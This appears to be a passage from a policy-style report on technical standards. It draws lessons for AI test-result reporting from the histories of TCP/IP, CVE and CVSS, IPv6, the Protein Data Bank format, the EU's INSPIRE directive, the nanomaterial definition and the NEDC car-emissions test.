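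The remaining possible explanation is TCP/IP's head start. Noel Chiappa, commenting on Russell's article in a 2013 message to an Internet history mailing list, thought it focused too much on committees and too little on the people already using TCP/IP. Arthur's model shows how such a lead can become permanent, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Jakobs, in *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?* (2013), points out that in 1984 the Internet's mail protocol had hardly any users, least of all in Europe, while OSI's mail standard, X.400, had the support of most Western governments and many large suppliers. Jakobs blames X.400's failure on bad timing, inadequate first products and an ill-advised change of approach midway. The head start can explain why OSI couldn't catch up by 1990, but not why OSI's backers wasted the years before that.

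It also isn't clear that customers got stuck with the worse technology. Following Liebowitz and Margolis, Maathuis and Smit searched the trade press of the time for evidence that people knew of a better option and still didn't take it. In 1988 one expert rated TCP and IP as nearly equal to their OSI counterparts, but thought the Internet's programs for mail, file transfer and remote login were years behind. Meanwhile the head of a European network said TCP/IP was the only usable open set of protocols, since OSI still lacked basics such as remote file access. OSI had the fuller design, but customers couldn't yet install it, so it's hard to call their choice of the plainer TCP/IP a mistake.

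Most likely, public money produced free, working code, which attracted users while OSI's committees were still arguing, and those users then attracted companies and more users. Being narrow made IP easier to build and to run over whatever networks people had, but OSI also had a narrow layer, the Connectionless Network Protocol (CLNP), which did much the same job. In 1992 some of the Internet's own leaders recommended considering CLNP as IP's replacement. Russell presents the engineers' furious rejection as prejudice against anything from OSI. Dave Crocker, who served on the Internet's standards steering group at the time, disputed this in another 2013 message, saying that CLNP had a reasonable chance until the senior board chose it without waiting for the community to finish its evaluation.

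On either account, CLNP was a serious technical candidate. The contest was therefore between two similar narrow layers, one of which came bundled with an enormous program of further standards that also needed agreement. The Internet's designers could keep their ambitions small partly because they had few people to please, whereas a committee that includes every competitor will find it much harder to leave things out. In a 2026 exchange on the same mailing list, Andrew Sullivan summarized Russell's 2014 book as arguing that the Internet's designers had to satisfy one customer, the Defense Department, while OSI was in important ways the more open process.

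### A list of names without a theory

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) grew out of an internal problem at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government. MITRE's security staff used tools from several companies to look for weaknesses in its computers and for signs of attack. Each tool had its own database of flaws, and the staff couldn't join the databases.

*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files between computers. One database called it "nfs-guess", another called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and an official advisory covered it along with other flaws under a third title. Nobody could tell how many NFS flaws there were. One tool ran 13 checks for them, its documentation cited 6 advisories, and two other databases returned 20 and 4 results. *A Progress Report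 on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker, 2002) reports that twelve organizations used twelve different names for a better-known flaw in a web phonebook program.

Matching the databases directly would have taken a separate translation for every pair, or n(n − 1)/2 translations for n databases. Twelve databases would need 66 translations, but only twelve if each were matched to one common list. Mann and Christey accepted that translating through a list would lose some precision, since one company's entry might cover three of another's.

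Mann and Christey argued against waiting for other researchers to finish a full classification of flaws. Their main precedent was chemistry. Antoine Lavoisier and colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787, and chemists worked from a plain list for more than eighty years, until Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table in 1869. Mann and Christey suggest that the list helped chemists communicate well enough to find the table. Lavoisier's list also included light and heat, so a list can be useful even when parts of it are wrong. Zoologists once counted the grizzly, the Kodiak and the California golden bear as separate species and now count them as one, and Mann and Christey concluded from this that the people naming flaws should expect to revise their names too.

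They therefore proposed that an entry have only a unique name and a description long enough to tell it from the others. They had tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected, but couldn't do it reliably even inside MITRE. They reasoned that if a field that innocuous caused trouble, every additional field would give companies something else to disagree about. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, took a similar view in a May 1999 exchange among the list's reviewers. He said researchers didn't yet understand flaws well enough to classify them unambiguously, so an enumeration was about the best anyone could hope for.

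The list was immediately useful, even as a draft. By April 1999 it had 663 entries, and *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) reports that one commercial tool covered 30% of them and another 41%. Buyers had found such comparisons extremely slow and difficult, and MITRE made them easier without telling any company how to detect a flaw.

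MITRE still had to settle some questions of method, because it needed rules for what counts as one flaw. Under the rules that Martin and colleagues describe, two bugs of the same type in the same version of a program share an entry, but they get separate entries if one appears in a version where the other doesn't. This rule and a companion one took a year and a half of revisions to settle, and MITRE had about fifteen other rules. An annual count of CVE entries therefore depends partly on these choices.

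### "Too basic", and then everywhere

MITRE published the first official CVE list, with 321 entries, in September 1999. Within weeks, it drew complaints from Marcus Ranum, who ran the security company Network Flight Recorder. Royds (1999) quoted them in a reply on a mailing list for firewall specialists. Ranum liked the idea of common terms but thought nobody would want to read an alert about "CVE-1999-0002" when it could describe the attack in words. He also found the list "too basic", since it didn't reliably record the affected hardware, files or software versions. His company would have had to add more than 500 items before it could rely on the list, and he expected competitors to wait and see. Royds added that the board choosing the entries included no ordinary users.

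Doty (1999), of the rival company Internet Security Systems, agreed that the list lacked important information and gave users no way to search for, say, all the high-risk flaws in one kind of software. But Doty thought a common tag would be a clear improvement, and the company was already making its scanner searchable by CVE name.

The objections about missing information were correct, but they didn't matter much for adoption. A product could keep its own names and descriptions as long as customers could search by CVE name and see that name in the results, so companies gave up very little by joining. This was roughly the arrangement Ranum preferred, with the words first and the number in brackets. Martin and colleagues report that 15 products were on their way to compatibility in October 1999, 30 six months later, and 81 by May 2002. These were declarations of intent, and MITRE was only beginning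 to test a formal evaluation in 2002, so the counts show that companies endorsed the standard but not how well they used it.

MITRE also let other organizations assign numbers. A software company could take a block of unused numbers and attach one to a flaw before announcing it, without telling MITRE what the flaw was. This kept secrets among fewer people and spread the work. More than 400 organizations can now assign numbers. They and MITRE published about 40,000 entries in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025, compared with 321 in the first list.

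### Severity scores on top of the names

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) appeared in 2005, six years after the first CVE list, and people have argued about it ever since. It is a common method for rating the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10, maintained by FIRST, an association of security response teams.

Version 3.1 shows how it works. An assessor labels the possible damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as high, low or none, which the formula converts to 0.56, 0.22 or 0. Four more labels describe the attack: where it can come from (AV), how complicated it is (AC), what access the attacker already needs (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). If the damage stays within the flawed component,

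Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, or zero if there is no impact.

Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. Under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), it gets the maximum exploitability score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The damage to confidentiality is high and there is none to integrity or availability, so its impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sum of the two scores rounds up to 7.5.

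Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticized the formula in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). The labels are ordinal, meaning that "high" is worse than "low" by no defined amount, yet the formula multiplies and adds them as if they were measurements. The paper also objected that the formula's designers had never adequately justified the weights, and that organizations treat the score as a measure of risk when it covers only technical severity.

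A small change in the weights can reverse the ranking of two flaws. A flaw that is as easy to attack as Heartbleed but does low damage in all three categories scores 7.3, slightly below Heartbleed's 7.5. If the designers had set "low" at 0.25 instead of 0.22, it would score 7.6 and rank above Heartbleed.

FIRST has revised the scoring system several times. Version 2 gave Heartbleed only 5.0, which many people found absurd for one of the most serious flaws of the decade. Version 4, published in 2023, dropped the old formula and based its scores on experts' rankings of groups of similar flaws. Heartbleed has remained CVE-2014-0160 throughout, so a company can look up its old and new scores under the same number. The company can also use the number to find the estimated chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, or to check whether the US government already knows of attacks.

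That is the best evidence in either history for leaving methods open. But an optional method on top of a registry can still become hard to change once other people write it into their rules. Under payment-card rules, for example, a company fails its external security scan if the scan finds a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more, so changing the CVSS formula can change who passes.

### What one shared list costs

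Keeping a list of names took a lot of work from the beginning. In the summer of 2000, MITRE collected about 8,400 records of older flaws from security companies and researchers. By the time of the 2002 progress report, it had discarded 2,500 as duplicates or as outside its definition, sent 3,900 back for more information and set 1,100 aside for study. The remaining 900 produced 563 proposed entries. While the staff worked on the older flaws, a backlog of newer ones built up.

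A more serious backlog came later, in NIST's National Vulnerability Database. NIST adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, which is roughly the information Ranum and Doty had complained was missing. In February 2024 it sharply cut back this work. CVE kept issuing numbers, but many security teams had built their software around NIST's additions and now had thousands of entries without them. In March 2025 NIST said that submissions had risen by 32% during 2024 and that its backlog was still growing. CVE's founders had made the list manageable by leaving out the difficult fields, but users still needed those fields, and for two decades one public agency had filled them in free of charge.

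The list itself nearly lost its funding soon afterwards. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE board that its government contract would run out the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which pays for the program, extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment. Some board members announced a foundation that could take over the list, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May.

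More funders would make the program safer, but more lists could bring back the problem that Mann and Christey set out to solve. If three organizations number flaws independently, somebody has to match the numbers again. One list can carry competing scores without much trouble, but competing lists are less useful to everyone, so a registry's survival tends to depend on whoever funds it.

### Two winners are weak evidence

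IP and CVE both solved an immediate problem for people who had working systems that couldn't be joined. Early users could keep their existing network cables or their scanners' own names for vulnerabilities. The designers put off disputes they couldn't settle, and the US government paid for the work, so anyone could use the result for free.

These conditions could explain why both succeeded, even if the order of standardization mattered little. CVE does fit the prediction that a shared format works well when several usable methods exist and people can't compare them, since MITRE showed which scanner covered more of the CVE list. The evidence that both were adopted is overwhelming. But nobody in these histories followed what buyers did with the scanner comparison, or measured whether administrators fixed flaws sooner because the flaws had common names, so the claim that either improved safety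 is plausible but mostly untested.

These cases are also a biased sample, since people write histories of IP and CVE because they won. Suppose that narrow and broad standards both succeed 5% of the time, and that engineers start 400 narrow ones and 20 broad ones because narrow ones take less work. About 20 narrow standards and one broad standard would succeed. A reader who knew only the successes would conclude that narrowness helped, although it made no difference to the odds.

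The failures therefore deserve as much attention, and some of them were narrow too. CLNP lost to IP despite doing nearly the same job. MITRE tried to repeat its success with CVE for viruses, which security companies also called by different names. Its Common Malware Enumeration, launched in 2005, used the same basic idea of one shared identifier for each threat, but it faded within a few years because new variants multiplied too quickly for a central list to keep up.

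Even a fair sample of computing standards might not tell us much about safety reports, because mistakes in the reports can go unnoticed for much longer. If a programmer gets an IP header wrong, the packet usually doesn't arrive and the programmer finds out the same day, whereas a vague safety report causes no immediate failure and it may be years before anybody needs the missing detail.

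## Histories in which the common format became the obstacle

The Internet Protocol left most things open but fixed the length of an address, and engineers have been trying to move the internet off that length since the 1990s. Biologists ran into similar limits with a file layout designed for punched cards. The EU's common format for environmental map data had plenty of room but required too much. In all three cases people could still choose their own methods, so the format itself caused the trouble.

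### Thirty-two bits

IP version 4 uses 32-bit addresses, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations, fewer than one per person. The designers settled on this length in the late 1970s, when the network connected at most a few hundred computers, and Vint Cerf has since described it as a choice made for an experiment. People came to regret the choice, but it was probably sensible at the time. Using 128-bit addresses would have added 24 bytes to every packet header, more than doubling its length and adding about four milliseconds per packet on a 50-kilobit line of the time.

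By the early 1990s engineers could see that IP version 4 addresses would run out. They published the first specification of version 6, with 128-bit addresses, in December 1995. The last large blocks of unused version 4 addresses went to the regional registries in February 2011. In 2026, thirty years after that specification, about half of Google's users reach it over version 6. This figure covers only Google's users, not all internet traffic, and the share varies widely between countries.

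Every IP packet begins with a version number, but that didn't make it easy to move from version 4 to version 6. An old router that finds a 6 there can't read the rest of the packet or shorten the new address to fit the old field, so a computer that has only version 6 can't communicate directly with one that has only version 4. A company that adopts version 6 therefore has to keep version 4 running until nearly everyone else has moved. It maintains two sets of addresses and security rules, and its customers may notice no difference. This is close to the waiting problem that Farrell and Saloner described, except that here the first to move can't leave the old standard when they adopt the new one.

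Meanwhile a workaround eased the shortage of public internet addresses. A home router can give each device a private address and rewrite outgoing packets so they all appear to come from one public address. Any household could adopt this alone, so it spread quickly and made fixing the shortage much less urgent. But an outside computer can't easily start a connection to a device behind such a router, so designers of internet calling and file-sharing programs had to invent further workarounds. Public addresses also became expensive. Since February 2024 Amazon's cloud service has charged half a cent an hour for each one, or about $44 a year.

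### A file as wide as a punched card

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 with seven structures. It is both a registry, which gives each structure an identifier such as 4HHB (a form of haemoglobin), and a format for recording where the atoms are.

The Protein Data Bank file format used 80-character lines because a punched card has 80 columns. Each atom had its own line, and each piece of information had a fixed set of columns. A program could find an atom's first coordinate by reading characters 31 to 38. This made the files easy to read, but widening any field would have shifted everything after it and broken the programs that relied on those positions.

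| What the format or registry records | Characters | Most it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Atom's number | 5 | 99,999 atoms |
| Label of the chain the atom belongs to | 1 | 62 chains, using capitals, small letters and digits |
| Position along the chain | 4 | 9,999 positions |
| Code for the chemical building block | 3 | 46,656 codes |
| Structure's identifier | 4, starting with a digit from 1 to 9 | 419,904 structures |

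The Protein Data Bank's original file format had a narrow column for numbering atoms, which limited each file to 99,999 atoms. That was enough for a small protein, which has a few thousand, but a ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells, can have well over 100,000. The archive had to split such structures across several files with separate identifiers. This damaged the registry, because each file held only part of the molecule and anyone who counted entries counted the same molecule several times.

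Crystallographers began work on a replacement, now called PDBx/mmCIF, in 1990 and finished the first version in 1997. It identifies each value by name instead of position, and a separate machine-readable dictionary defines the names. Values can be as long as necessary, and adding a field doesn't disturb the old ones. The archive made PDBx/mmCIF its main format in 2014 and rejoined the split structures. It began requiring the format for submissions from crystallographers in July 2019, 22 years after the first version.

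Laboratories had decades of software that read only the old files. The archive kept producing old-style files for every structure that fit the format, which saved laboratories a lot of work but also let them put off rewriting their programs. They can't put it off much longer. The three-character codes for chemical building blocks ran out in 2023, and the new five-character codes don't fit in the old format's columns. The archive also expects to run out of four-character identifiers before the end of the decade. The new identifiers have eight characters after a prefix, so 4HHB becomes pdb_00004hhb.

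Even so, the archive was very successful. The format didn't specify how to determine a structure, so the archive could take results from X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance and, later, electron microscopes good enough to locate atoms. Journals helped by refusing to publish a structure unless its discoverers deposited it. From 1994, teams in a regular contest predicted structures that laboratories had solved but not yet released, and the organizers scored the predictions against the measured coordinates. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 structures from the archive, and in the 2020 contest many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

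AlphaFold's success is evidence for common tests as well as common formats. Without the protein structure prediction contest, nobody would have known so clearly which method was best. But the organizers could only build that test because biologists had been recording structures in one format for more than twenty years.

The archive also helped people find bad work, because its format gave outsiders something specific to check. In 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham concluded that one of its researchers had probably fabricated about a dozen structures, after other crystallographers found physically implausible features in deposited data. The format hadn't prevented the fraud, and some of the structures had been in use for years.

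Biologists recorded the right facts in a cramped layout, and the archive's staff later converted the old entries. If the biologists had waited for a well-designed format, they would have had no common one until 1997. This is a reason to agree on formats early, since software can translate a clumsy record but can't recover a measurement that nobody wrote down.

### A format for everything on the map

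INSPIRE, a directive the EU adopted in 2007, obliges public authorities to share the environmental map data they already hold. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2007/2/EC establishing an Infrastructure for Spatial Information* (2022) uses the 2010 volcanic eruption in Iceland to explain why data from different countries should fit together. Air traffic controllers and health officials urgently needed data on pollution and visibility from across Europe.

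The INSPIRE directive covers 34 themes, including rivers, protected sites and land cover. For each dataset, authorities had to write a standard description (metadata), put the data online and convert them to a common data model for the theme. The default encoding was Geography Markup Language (GML), a text format that allows nested objects. INSPIRE didn't require anyone to collect new data, and it set no rules on the scale or quality of maps. This makes it an unusually clear example of a law that standardized the format without standardizing the method.

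Most of the deadlines had passed by the end of 2020, but no member state had met all the requirements. Across the EU and four neighbouring countries, an average of 50% of datasets followed the common models, and only 42% could be both viewed and downloaded. The 50% figure somewhat understates the effort, because many countries listed their original datasets alongside the converted ones and never intended to convert everything.

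Some countries ran two systems, a fuller one for their own users and a more limited one to comply with the directive. Luxembourg's national map portal had more than 50,000 visitors a day, while its separate INSPIRE section offered only a subset of the data. Authorities that ran a second system mainly to comply tended to pay little attention to its usability, and users preferred the national systems. On the scale of three degrees of adoption, these countries had filled in the fields without changing their practice.

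The European Commission found that countries had removed datasets that didn't follow the common models, often the more detailed ones, to improve their compliance scores, so scores could rise while the public got less data. France listed 29,700 datasets in 2016 and 214 in 2020, though the main reason given is that it chose to concentrate on maps covering the whole country.

The worst design choice was to build each data model around the combined needs of its most advanced users. A town planner who wanted the outline of a flood zone got a structure designed for specialists. The designers also assumed that software companies would support the more unusual features once the law required them, but the companies rarely did. Ordinary mapping programs handled the nested GML poorly, and users called it cumbersome.

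Before the INSPIRE directive passed, the Commission forecast benefits of €680 million to €1,660 million against costs of €77 million to €161 million. Nobody has been able to check this properly, because few countries recorded their costs and many couldn't separate them from the costs of their other mapping work. In a 2021 consultation, 32 of 69 respondents thought the costs outweighed the benefits and 24 thought the reverse. Most respondents worked for the public bodies that had to pay for the conversion, so they probably gave more weight to the costs.

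### Too rigid, or not strict enough?

Faveri and colleagues blame both the INSPIRE directive's rigid specifications and its reliance on voluntary technical guidelines, which countries followed unevenly. Both complaints can be right. The designers spent much of their effort on the wrong fields, specifying data models in great detail but leaving each country to write its own licences. A company could therefore find data on two rivers in matching formats and still not know whether it was allowed to combine them.

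According to Faveri and colleagues, the specifications were designed for maps that rarely change, so they also worked poorly with live sensors. The evidence for this is thinner. The Commission's evaluation mentions pilot projects that had trouble reconciling annual data with real-time traffic information, and it recommends considering data from connected devices in future. But it also lists air quality among the areas where INSPIRE and environmental reporting had been successfully aligned, and countries supply air quality readings in real time. The mismatch therefore affected some fields but not all.

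INSPIRE worked best where people had a reason to share data. More than 100 marine institutions wanted to combine their data, so they agreed among themselves on more precise common standards based on INSPIRE's principles. The European Commission recommends leaving such groups some freedom in how they apply the common models.

The descriptions of datasets also did better than the datasets themselves. Although only 59% of the descriptions met the full specification in 2020, they made existing maps much easier to find. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would keep the rules on descriptions and discovery, which the Commission considers still fit for purpose, and repeal the regulation containing the common data models.

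Legislators aren't convinced that the thick layer should be removed entirely. *Omnibus VIII* (2026), a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing, reports that the member states' governments want to restore minimum requirements for data interoperability. Parliament's environment committee voted 58 to 9 in September 2026 to keep some of the deleted provisions in simpler form.

wetransform's *European Spatial Data Infrastructures* argues that dropping the common models will fragment the data and waste the money authorities spent on conversion. wetransform sells conversion services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the timetable it describes does look awkward. The Commission planned to switch off its central compliance checker in March 2026 without a replacement, while the legal duties would last until at least late 2027. A possible new law on core map data might then bring back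 common models for 14 of the themes in 2030 or 2031. An authority that stops converting now may have to start again.

### Making a format easier to leave

A version number is useful, and Batzner and colleagues include one in their schema for AI test results, but IP shows that a version number alone does little. The format also needs a rule for how old software should handle additions. If the rule is "ignore any field you don't recognize", an old program can still read the rest of a newer record. That works for a comment or an extra measurement, but it is dangerous if the new field marks the score as invalid, so designers need a way to flag fields that a program must not ignore.

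Optional fields would have saved many INSPIRE authorities a lot of work, but they reduce the number of records that can be compared. Suppose a reporting format for AI tests has six optional fields, and each developer independently fills in each field 70% of the time. The chance that two developers both fill in a particular field is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The chance that both fill in all six is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. A short list of required fields avoids the worst of this problem, provided the designers choose the fields that people need for comparisons.

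Extension points let users add fields the designers didn't foresee. PDBx/mmCIF does this through its dictionary. An AI format could begin with fields for questions and answers and later add one for the log of an agent's work. But if one company calls its new field "time limit" and another calls its field "maximum duration", a reader may not realize they mean the same thing. If both say "time limit" but only one counts the time the agent spends waiting for a program to finish, a reader may wrongly treat the two limits as equivalent. Somebody has to maintain the dictionary and settle such cases, which brings back some of the central coordination that extension points were meant to avoid.

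Converters let people switch to a new format at different times, though they usually lose something in one direction. A program can easily turn an old protein file into a new one. To convert a new file back, it may have to rename chains labelled AA and AB or split the file, because the old format's chain column is only one character wide. Converters can also keep the old format in use longer, as the home router did for version 4 internet addresses.

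Review dates only help if someone has to act on the review. INSPIRE's mid-term evaluation, published in 2016, identified technical complexity as the main obstacle. The Commission's research centre began defining simpler encodings in 2018, but the Commission didn't propose removing the data models from the law until December 2025. An expiry date would have forced an earlier decision, but the common models might have lapsed before anyone agreed on a successor. wetransform suggests a compromise in which the law names the uses the data must support and makes a standing body responsible for the technical rules. That body could replace an encoding without new legislation, but users would have to trust it not to change the rules too often.

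Every change can also make progress harder to track. In 2019 the Commission replaced countries' own reports of their compliance with automatic checks. The number of member states in the top group for metadata fell from 20 in 2016 to 11 in 2020. The new checks were stricter and more reliable, but the two sets of figures can't be compared directly, so they don't show whether the metadata had improved. Running both systems for a year would have given an estimate of how much of the fall came from the new checks.

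Keeping the underlying data gives people another way to repair old records. The PDB-REDO project takes experimental data that crystallographers deposited years ago and recalculates the structures with newer software, which makes old and new results easier to compare. AI developers could similarly keep every question, answer and setting from a test and rescore the answers when the format or scoring rule changes. They might not be able to publish all of it, because answers about dangerous biology could help an attacker and published questions could end up in a model's training data. An outside body with secure storage could hold the material instead, though it would need money and the developers' trust.

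## Histories of standardized measurement and protection methods

In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial before laboratories had an agreed way to identify one. European regulators did have an agreed test for car emissions, and they kept it for about two decades while the gap between its results and emissions on the road grew. The first Wi-Fi standard also specified a method, for encrypting traffic, and cryptographers broke it within a few years. People cite the nanomaterial definition as a reason to standardize methods early and the other two histories as reasons not to, but all three are less clear-cut than that.

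### A threshold without a measurement

Some substances behave differently in the body when their particles are extremely small, so regulators want to know which products contain them. Scientist Live's *A new report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC)* reproduces the European Commission's definition, under which a material is a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Particles stuck together in clumps also count.

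Suppose a pigment sample contains 1,000 particles, of which 600 are 80 nanometres across and 400 are 150. One analyst measures every particle with an electron microscope, finds that 60% are under 100 nanometres and reports that the pigment is a nanomaterial. Another analyst uses an instrument that infers size from how particles move through a liquid, so it can't distinguish a clump from a single large particle. If 300 of the small particles have stuck together in threes, the instrument registers 300 small particles, 100 clumps and 400 large particles. Only 300 of these 800 objects, or 37.5%, are under 100 nanometres, so the second analyst reports that the same pigment is not a nanomaterial.

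Instruments that measure mass cause a different problem. A particle's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, so a gram of 20-nanometre particles contains 1,000 times as many particles as a gram of 200-nanometre ones. If a fraction m of a material's mass is in 20-nanometre particles and the rest is in 200-nanometre particles, the small ones' share by number is

1000m / (1000m + 1 − m).

The converted figure reaches 50% when m is only 0.1%. If one laboratory measures m as 0.05% and another as 0.15%, their converted figures are 33% and 60%, so a difference of a thousandth of the mass leads them to opposite legal conclusions.

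Scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre soon published a report on what the definition required of laboratories, with examples of unsolved measurement problems. They concluded that laboratories would have to combine several techniques, each of which still needed validation. The centre also worked with pigment manufacturers to try out the instruments those companies already owned, and its report on that work discusses how hard it was to get a simple, unambiguous answer from the instruments.

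### Forty techniques and a decision tree

The EU then paid for a research project, NanoDefine, to make the definition usable. It ran from November 2013 to 2017 and had 29 partners in 11 countries. According to Faveri and colleagues, the partners evaluated more than 40 measurement techniques, compared results between laboratories and wrote 23 detailed procedures for preparing samples, measuring them, analysing the data and checking quality. One published comparison, *How reliably can a material be classified as a nanomaterial?* (Babick, Mielke and colleagues, 2016), applied many techniques to the same materials to see which could classify them reliably.

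The NanoDefine partners wrote a decision scheme instead of choosing a single technique. A laboratory starts with a quick screening method and, if the result is unclear, moves to a more demanding one, usually electron microscopy. The partners also automated the analysis of microscope images so that results would depend less on the operator's judgement. A software tool, the NanoDefiner, takes a description of the material and recommends a technique. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the partners proposed their methods manual to the European standards committee on nanotechnology and recommended changes to the definition "based on analytical possibilities".

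The Commission had meant to review the definition by the end of 2014, but it didn't adopt a new one until June 2022. By then several EU laws, including the main one on chemicals, used the 2011 version, according to a Commission staff document (European Commission, 2022). The new version kept the 50% threshold and the range of 1 to 100 nanometres but changed some of what laboratories had to measure. Under the 2011 version, a material could qualify as a nanomaterial by having more than 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, the figure for a solid sphere 100 nanometres across. But a porous material made of large grains can exceed that figure too. Since 2022 laboratories may use surface area only to rule a material out, when it has less than 6 square metres per cubic centimetre.

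### Would an earlier method have been better?

Faveri and colleagues treat nanomaterials as the clearest example of lock-in, and argue that fixing incompatible systems afterwards takes "exponentially more effort". The case supports the narrower claim that a legal threshold without a way to measure it left manufacturers and inspectors unsure which materials it covered, and that resolving this took years of work.

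This case is a poor example of lock-in, though, because laboratories took up new procedures, the Commission revised the definition, and the project's tools could be adapted to the revision. No one seems to have been stuck with a method they wanted to abandon. Choosing a single method in 2011 might well have created that problem, because no technique then available worked for every material. If the Commission made a mistake, it was probably publishing the threshold before funding the measurement research. It could have done the research first or delayed any legal consequences.

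Another of their cases, the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, looks like better evidence for acting early. Twenty countries agreed on common rules while the network was still growing, and Faveri and colleagues credit this agreement with preventing fragmentation. But the convention provisionally kept the Morse apparatus, which many European telegraph offices already used. The agreement therefore came early in the international network's growth, but after people had settled on a method that worked.

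Hundreds of organizations have used the NanoDefiner software, which is good evidence of adoption but much weaker evidence of safety, because the definition sorts materials by size, not danger. Regulators can use a correct classification to identify which materials need closer study, but someone still has to find out whether those materials harm people.

### Twenty minutes on the rollers

The EU had an agreed method for measuring car emissions, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes while equipment measured its exhaust. Regulators last amended the test in the 1990s. In 2009 the EU set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, measured by this test, with fines for exceeding them.

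In *From laboratory to road*, a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) report that average official emissions fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, and that the annual decline rose from about 1% to about 3% after the limits were introduced. They compared the official figures with fuel use on the road, using records for 1.3 million cars in eight countries from fuel cards, company fleets, magazine tests and websites where drivers log their fuel purchases. Cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017.

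Applying those gaps to the official averages gives on-road emissions of roughly 184 grams per kilometre in 2001 and 165 in 2017. Real emissions per kilometre therefore fell by about 10%, while the official figures fell by 30%.

Manufacturers could widen this gap without breaking the rules, unlike in the Volkswagen scandal, which concerned illegal software and a different pollutant. They supplied the figures for air and tyre resistance that the rollers simulated, and independent laboratories measured higher values for the same cars. Manufacturers could also exploit every tolerance in the procedure. Testers switched off the air conditioning. The car stood still for almost a quarter of the test, so a system that stopped the engine at traffic lights saved more fuel in the test than on most real journeys.

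Suppose a manufacturer has to cut a model's official emissions by 5 grams per kilometre. A lighter body would cost €300 per car and save as much fuel on the road as in the test. Choosing the test car's tyres carefully and using the permitted tolerances would cost €10 per car and save no fuel on the road. The manufacturer gets the same credit either way, and if it chooses the lighter body, it has to compete with companies that didn't pay for one.

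The timing fits this explanation. Tietge and colleagues found that the gap jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model and had it retested. It stopped growing after 2015, when manufacturers had met that year's target and the next one was still years away. Changes in driving behaviour would be unlikely to produce that pattern, and the ICCT's earlier reports had found that they couldn't explain the growth. Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes. Tietge and colleagues cite estimates that tolerances in laboratory testing account for more than half of the gap, while a 2017 review, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, attributes less of it to margins in the test procedure and adds neglected causes such as rain, side winds and hills.

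The NEDC was also used to measure average fuel use, although ICCT's *From laboratory to road* (2014) points out that it wasn't originally designed for that. The temptation to game the test grew much stronger once taxes and fines depended on the results.

Official tests don't always drift this far from real driving. ICCT (2017) compared the EU with the United States, China and Japan and found that the gap had grown in all of them, but fastest in the EU. In a press release reposted in Brave New Europe's *ICCT*, Uwe Tietge of the ICCT credits the smaller American increase to independent testing of cars already on the road. That is plausible, but the countries also differed in their test cycles and in how much pressure their emission limits put on manufacturers.

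### What a bad test was still good for

Two laboratories that properly follow the same fuel-use test should get similar results for the same car. Road journeys vary, so without a common procedure each manufacturer could have advertised the fuel use measured on whichever route it preferred.

Because the test procedure barely changed, the ICCT could also detect the test's failure by comparing sixteen years of official figures with drivers' fuel records, which diverged over time. This was possible only because people outside the industry had recorded fuel use on the road.

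The test became worse at comparing one car with another because the gaps between official and on-road figures varied more from car to car as they grew. If every car had used 39% more fuel on the road, buyers could still have trusted the ranking. But a car with official emissions of 110 grams and a gap of 50% emits 165 on the road, while one with 115 grams and a gap of 25% emits 144, so a buyer who trusts the label picks the dirtier car. Governments that taxed cars by the official figure made the same mistake, and Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that eleven European countries lost about €10 billion in tax revenue this way in 2016.

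In September 2017 the EU began replacing the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a longer and faster test with tighter rules. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that ICCT researchers expected the WLTP to roughly halve the gap between test and on-road emissions and warned of new loopholes. Both predictions were about right. For cars registered in 2021, the Commission found that petrol models emitted 23.7% more CO2 on the road than in the test and diesels 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

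The gap between cars' official CO2 emissions and their emissions on the road is growing again, though slowly for most cars. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used readings from fuel meters inside about 8 million cars. For petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, the gap rose from 18% for those registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. They also estimate that the official emissions of new cars with engines fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while their emissions on the road fell by only 1%.

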